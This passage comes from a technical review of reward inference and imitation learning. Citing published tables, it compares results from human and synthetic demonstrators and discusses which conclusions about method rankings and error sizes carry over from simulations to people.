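- Changing only the wording of the question moved preferences towards the chosen model, but the effect was statistically significant only for some models in some settings.

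These results count against premise 3 in its simple form, because the same people with the same reward may depart from a model more or less depending on their instructions. The results also suggest a different way to make simulations relevant, by training people to behave more like the model. The failure in the new domain shows the limits of this approach, because in practice people would have to apply their training to tasks where nobody has assigned a reward.

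Assigning the reward also lets the experimenter test the whole argument from simulation. The experimenter could fit a synthetic demonstrator to people's choices under some assigned rewards, use it to predict the inference error under others, and then run the inference method on people's actual choices under those other rewards. If the predicted error is 0.8 and the actual error is 0.3, at least one of the argument's premises is false for that task.

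### Human and synthetic data compared

The most extensive direct comparisons come from imitation learning, where the score is how well the learner performs the task. They don't measure the error in an inferred reward, but they do show whether a conclusion about methods changes when the demonstrators are people. In the can task, Mandlekar and colleagues trained six methods on data from three sources. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts:

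| Method | Machine-generated | One experienced person | Six people of mixed skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC (plain imitation) | 64.7 | 95.3 | 86.0 |
| BC-RNN (imitation with memory) | 68.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| HBC (imitation with subgoals) | 40.7 | 100.0 | 91.3 |
| IRIS (subgoals and learned values) | 48.0 | 100.0 | 92.7 |
| BCQ (offline reinforcement learning) | 75.3 | 88.7 | 62.7 |
| CQL (offline reinforcement learning) | 1.3 | 38.0 | 22.0 |

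BCQ was the best method on machine-generated data and the second worst on both sets of human data, while CQL came last every time. The rank correlation between the first and last columns is only 0.26, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

Besides coming from a different source, the machine-generated data included many poor attempts, because the learning program that produced them was recorded at many stages of its training. Offline reinforcement learning can learn from failures as well as successes, which may be why it did well on those data. Mandlekar and colleagues also built a human dataset that paired a success with a failure from each starting position. On that dataset, BCQ succeeded 45% of the time and BC-RNN 70%. A lack of human failures is therefore unlikely to explain the whole reversal.

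Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents while varying over 50 design choices in adversarial imitation, which rewards an agent for fooling a classifier. In two simulated tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, they had demonstrations from both people and trained agents. If D is the probability that the classifier assigns to the behaviour being the demonstrator's, the best reward for the agent was

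ln D − ln(1 − D) with synthetic demonstrations

−ln(1 − D) with human demonstrations

Giving the classifier actions as well as states usually helped with synthetic demonstrations and hurt with human ones. Human demonstrations also worked better with smaller classifiers and stronger protection against overfitting.

Orsini and colleagues suggest an explanation for the difference in rewards. With a perfect classifier, the first reward makes the agent minimize a KL divergence, which is infinite if the agent ever enters a state that the demonstrator never visits. The second makes it minimize the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is never more than ln 2. If the agent spends 1% of its time in a state the demonstrator never visits, that state adds only about 0.0035 to the divergence. The second reward therefore penalizes the agent less when it can't match the demonstrator exactly.

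In these tasks, it often couldn't. The people stopped when they thought they had finished, while the agent's episodes all lasted exactly 200 steps. Some people also stopped before the door was fully open, where the task's reward is highest, and some of the hammer demonstrations were probably failures. The reversal may therefore come as much from how the demonstrations were recorded as from how people make decisions. Letting the synthetic demonstrator choose when to stop would show how much of the difference comes from having that option.

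Beliaev and Pedarsani met a similar problem with two Atari games. Their human data came from screenshots of web browsers, with different colours and a different sampling rate from the simulated game. The table shows the average game score for their method and for IQ, the method it extends:

| Training data | Space Invaders, IQ | Space Invaders, new method | Qbert, IQ | Qbert, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
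| Simulated | 754 | 768 | 8,092 | 8,049 |
| Human | 179 | 123 | 809 | 1,087 |
| Both | 755 | 910 | 8,182 | 9,336 |

Both methods did badly with human data alone, which Beliaev and Pedarsani attribute to the mismatch in recording. Adding the human data to the simulated data helped the new method but barely changed IQ's scores. This supports modelling each source separately, but it doesn't show that the new method recovered the players' rewards. The researchers examined recovered rewards only in gridworlds with simulated demonstrators.

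Rankings held up better in *AlpacaFarm* (2023), where Dubois, Li and colleagues prompted large language models to compare chatbot responses in place of people. They trained eleven models with simulated comparisons and with human ones, and the rankings matched. Training on human data also led to overoptimization. The simulation reproduced this when its annotators disagreed with each other and with themselves, but not when it used the consistent judgements of a single prompt.

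These annotators imitate human judgements directly, whereas most demonstrators in planted-reward experiments follow a bias that a researcher wrote down. The agreement therefore supports simulations built from human data much more strongly than those built from a theory.

### Which conclusions survive the change to people

One synthetic example is enough to show that something can happen. Shah and colleagues found that a method can predict behaviour well and still return a useless reward, and this finding doesn't depend on people resembling the simulated agents. It matters more with human data, because predictive accuracy is often the only score available for it.

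Failures under ideal conditions can also carry over to human data, depending on their cause. If a method fails with unlimited data and exact planning because its model can't distinguish two rewards, switching to human data won't help. The undetermined constant in the partial-return model is an example. Knox and colleagues found that, without a special correction, this model performed catastrophically in gridworlds where episodes can end, with both synthetic and human preferences.

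A failure caused by the simulated demonstrator may not recur with human ones. In Chan and colleagues' driving task, a driver that planned seven steps ahead revealed almost nothing about how much it valued speed, but more short-sighted drivers revealed more. A human driver could therefore be more informative than the simulated driver that made the method fail.

Rankings of methods are less secure. A ranking can stay the same even if every score changes, as in *AlpacaFarm*, and Knox and colleagues found that the regret model tended to lead to better policies with both synthetic and human preferences. But Mandlekar and colleagues and Orsini and colleagues show that changing the source can reverse the order. A ranking is more likely to hold when the gap between methods is large and its cause doesn't involve the demonstrator. For example, an exact planner is likely to remain better than a crude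 one if both use a behaviour model that suits people. A ranking of behaviour models depends on how people decide, so it needs to be tested with human data.

The sizes of the components are the least likely to transfer, because they depend on all three premises about people. They already vary among synthetic demonstrators, as the loss due to Shah and colleagues' neural planner did. There is no reason to expect people to match any of those figures.

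An experimenter can measure some of these errors in people by assigning them a reward. The total error is the distance between the inferred reward and the assigned one, provided the participants adopted it. Collecting more choices from the same people reduces the statistical error, and improving the planner or enlarging the reward class shows how much each change affects the total. But the experimenter has no exact model of a person's decision rule, and can only try better behaviour models and see how much error each one removes. Any remaining error may come from the model or from aims the participants brought with them.
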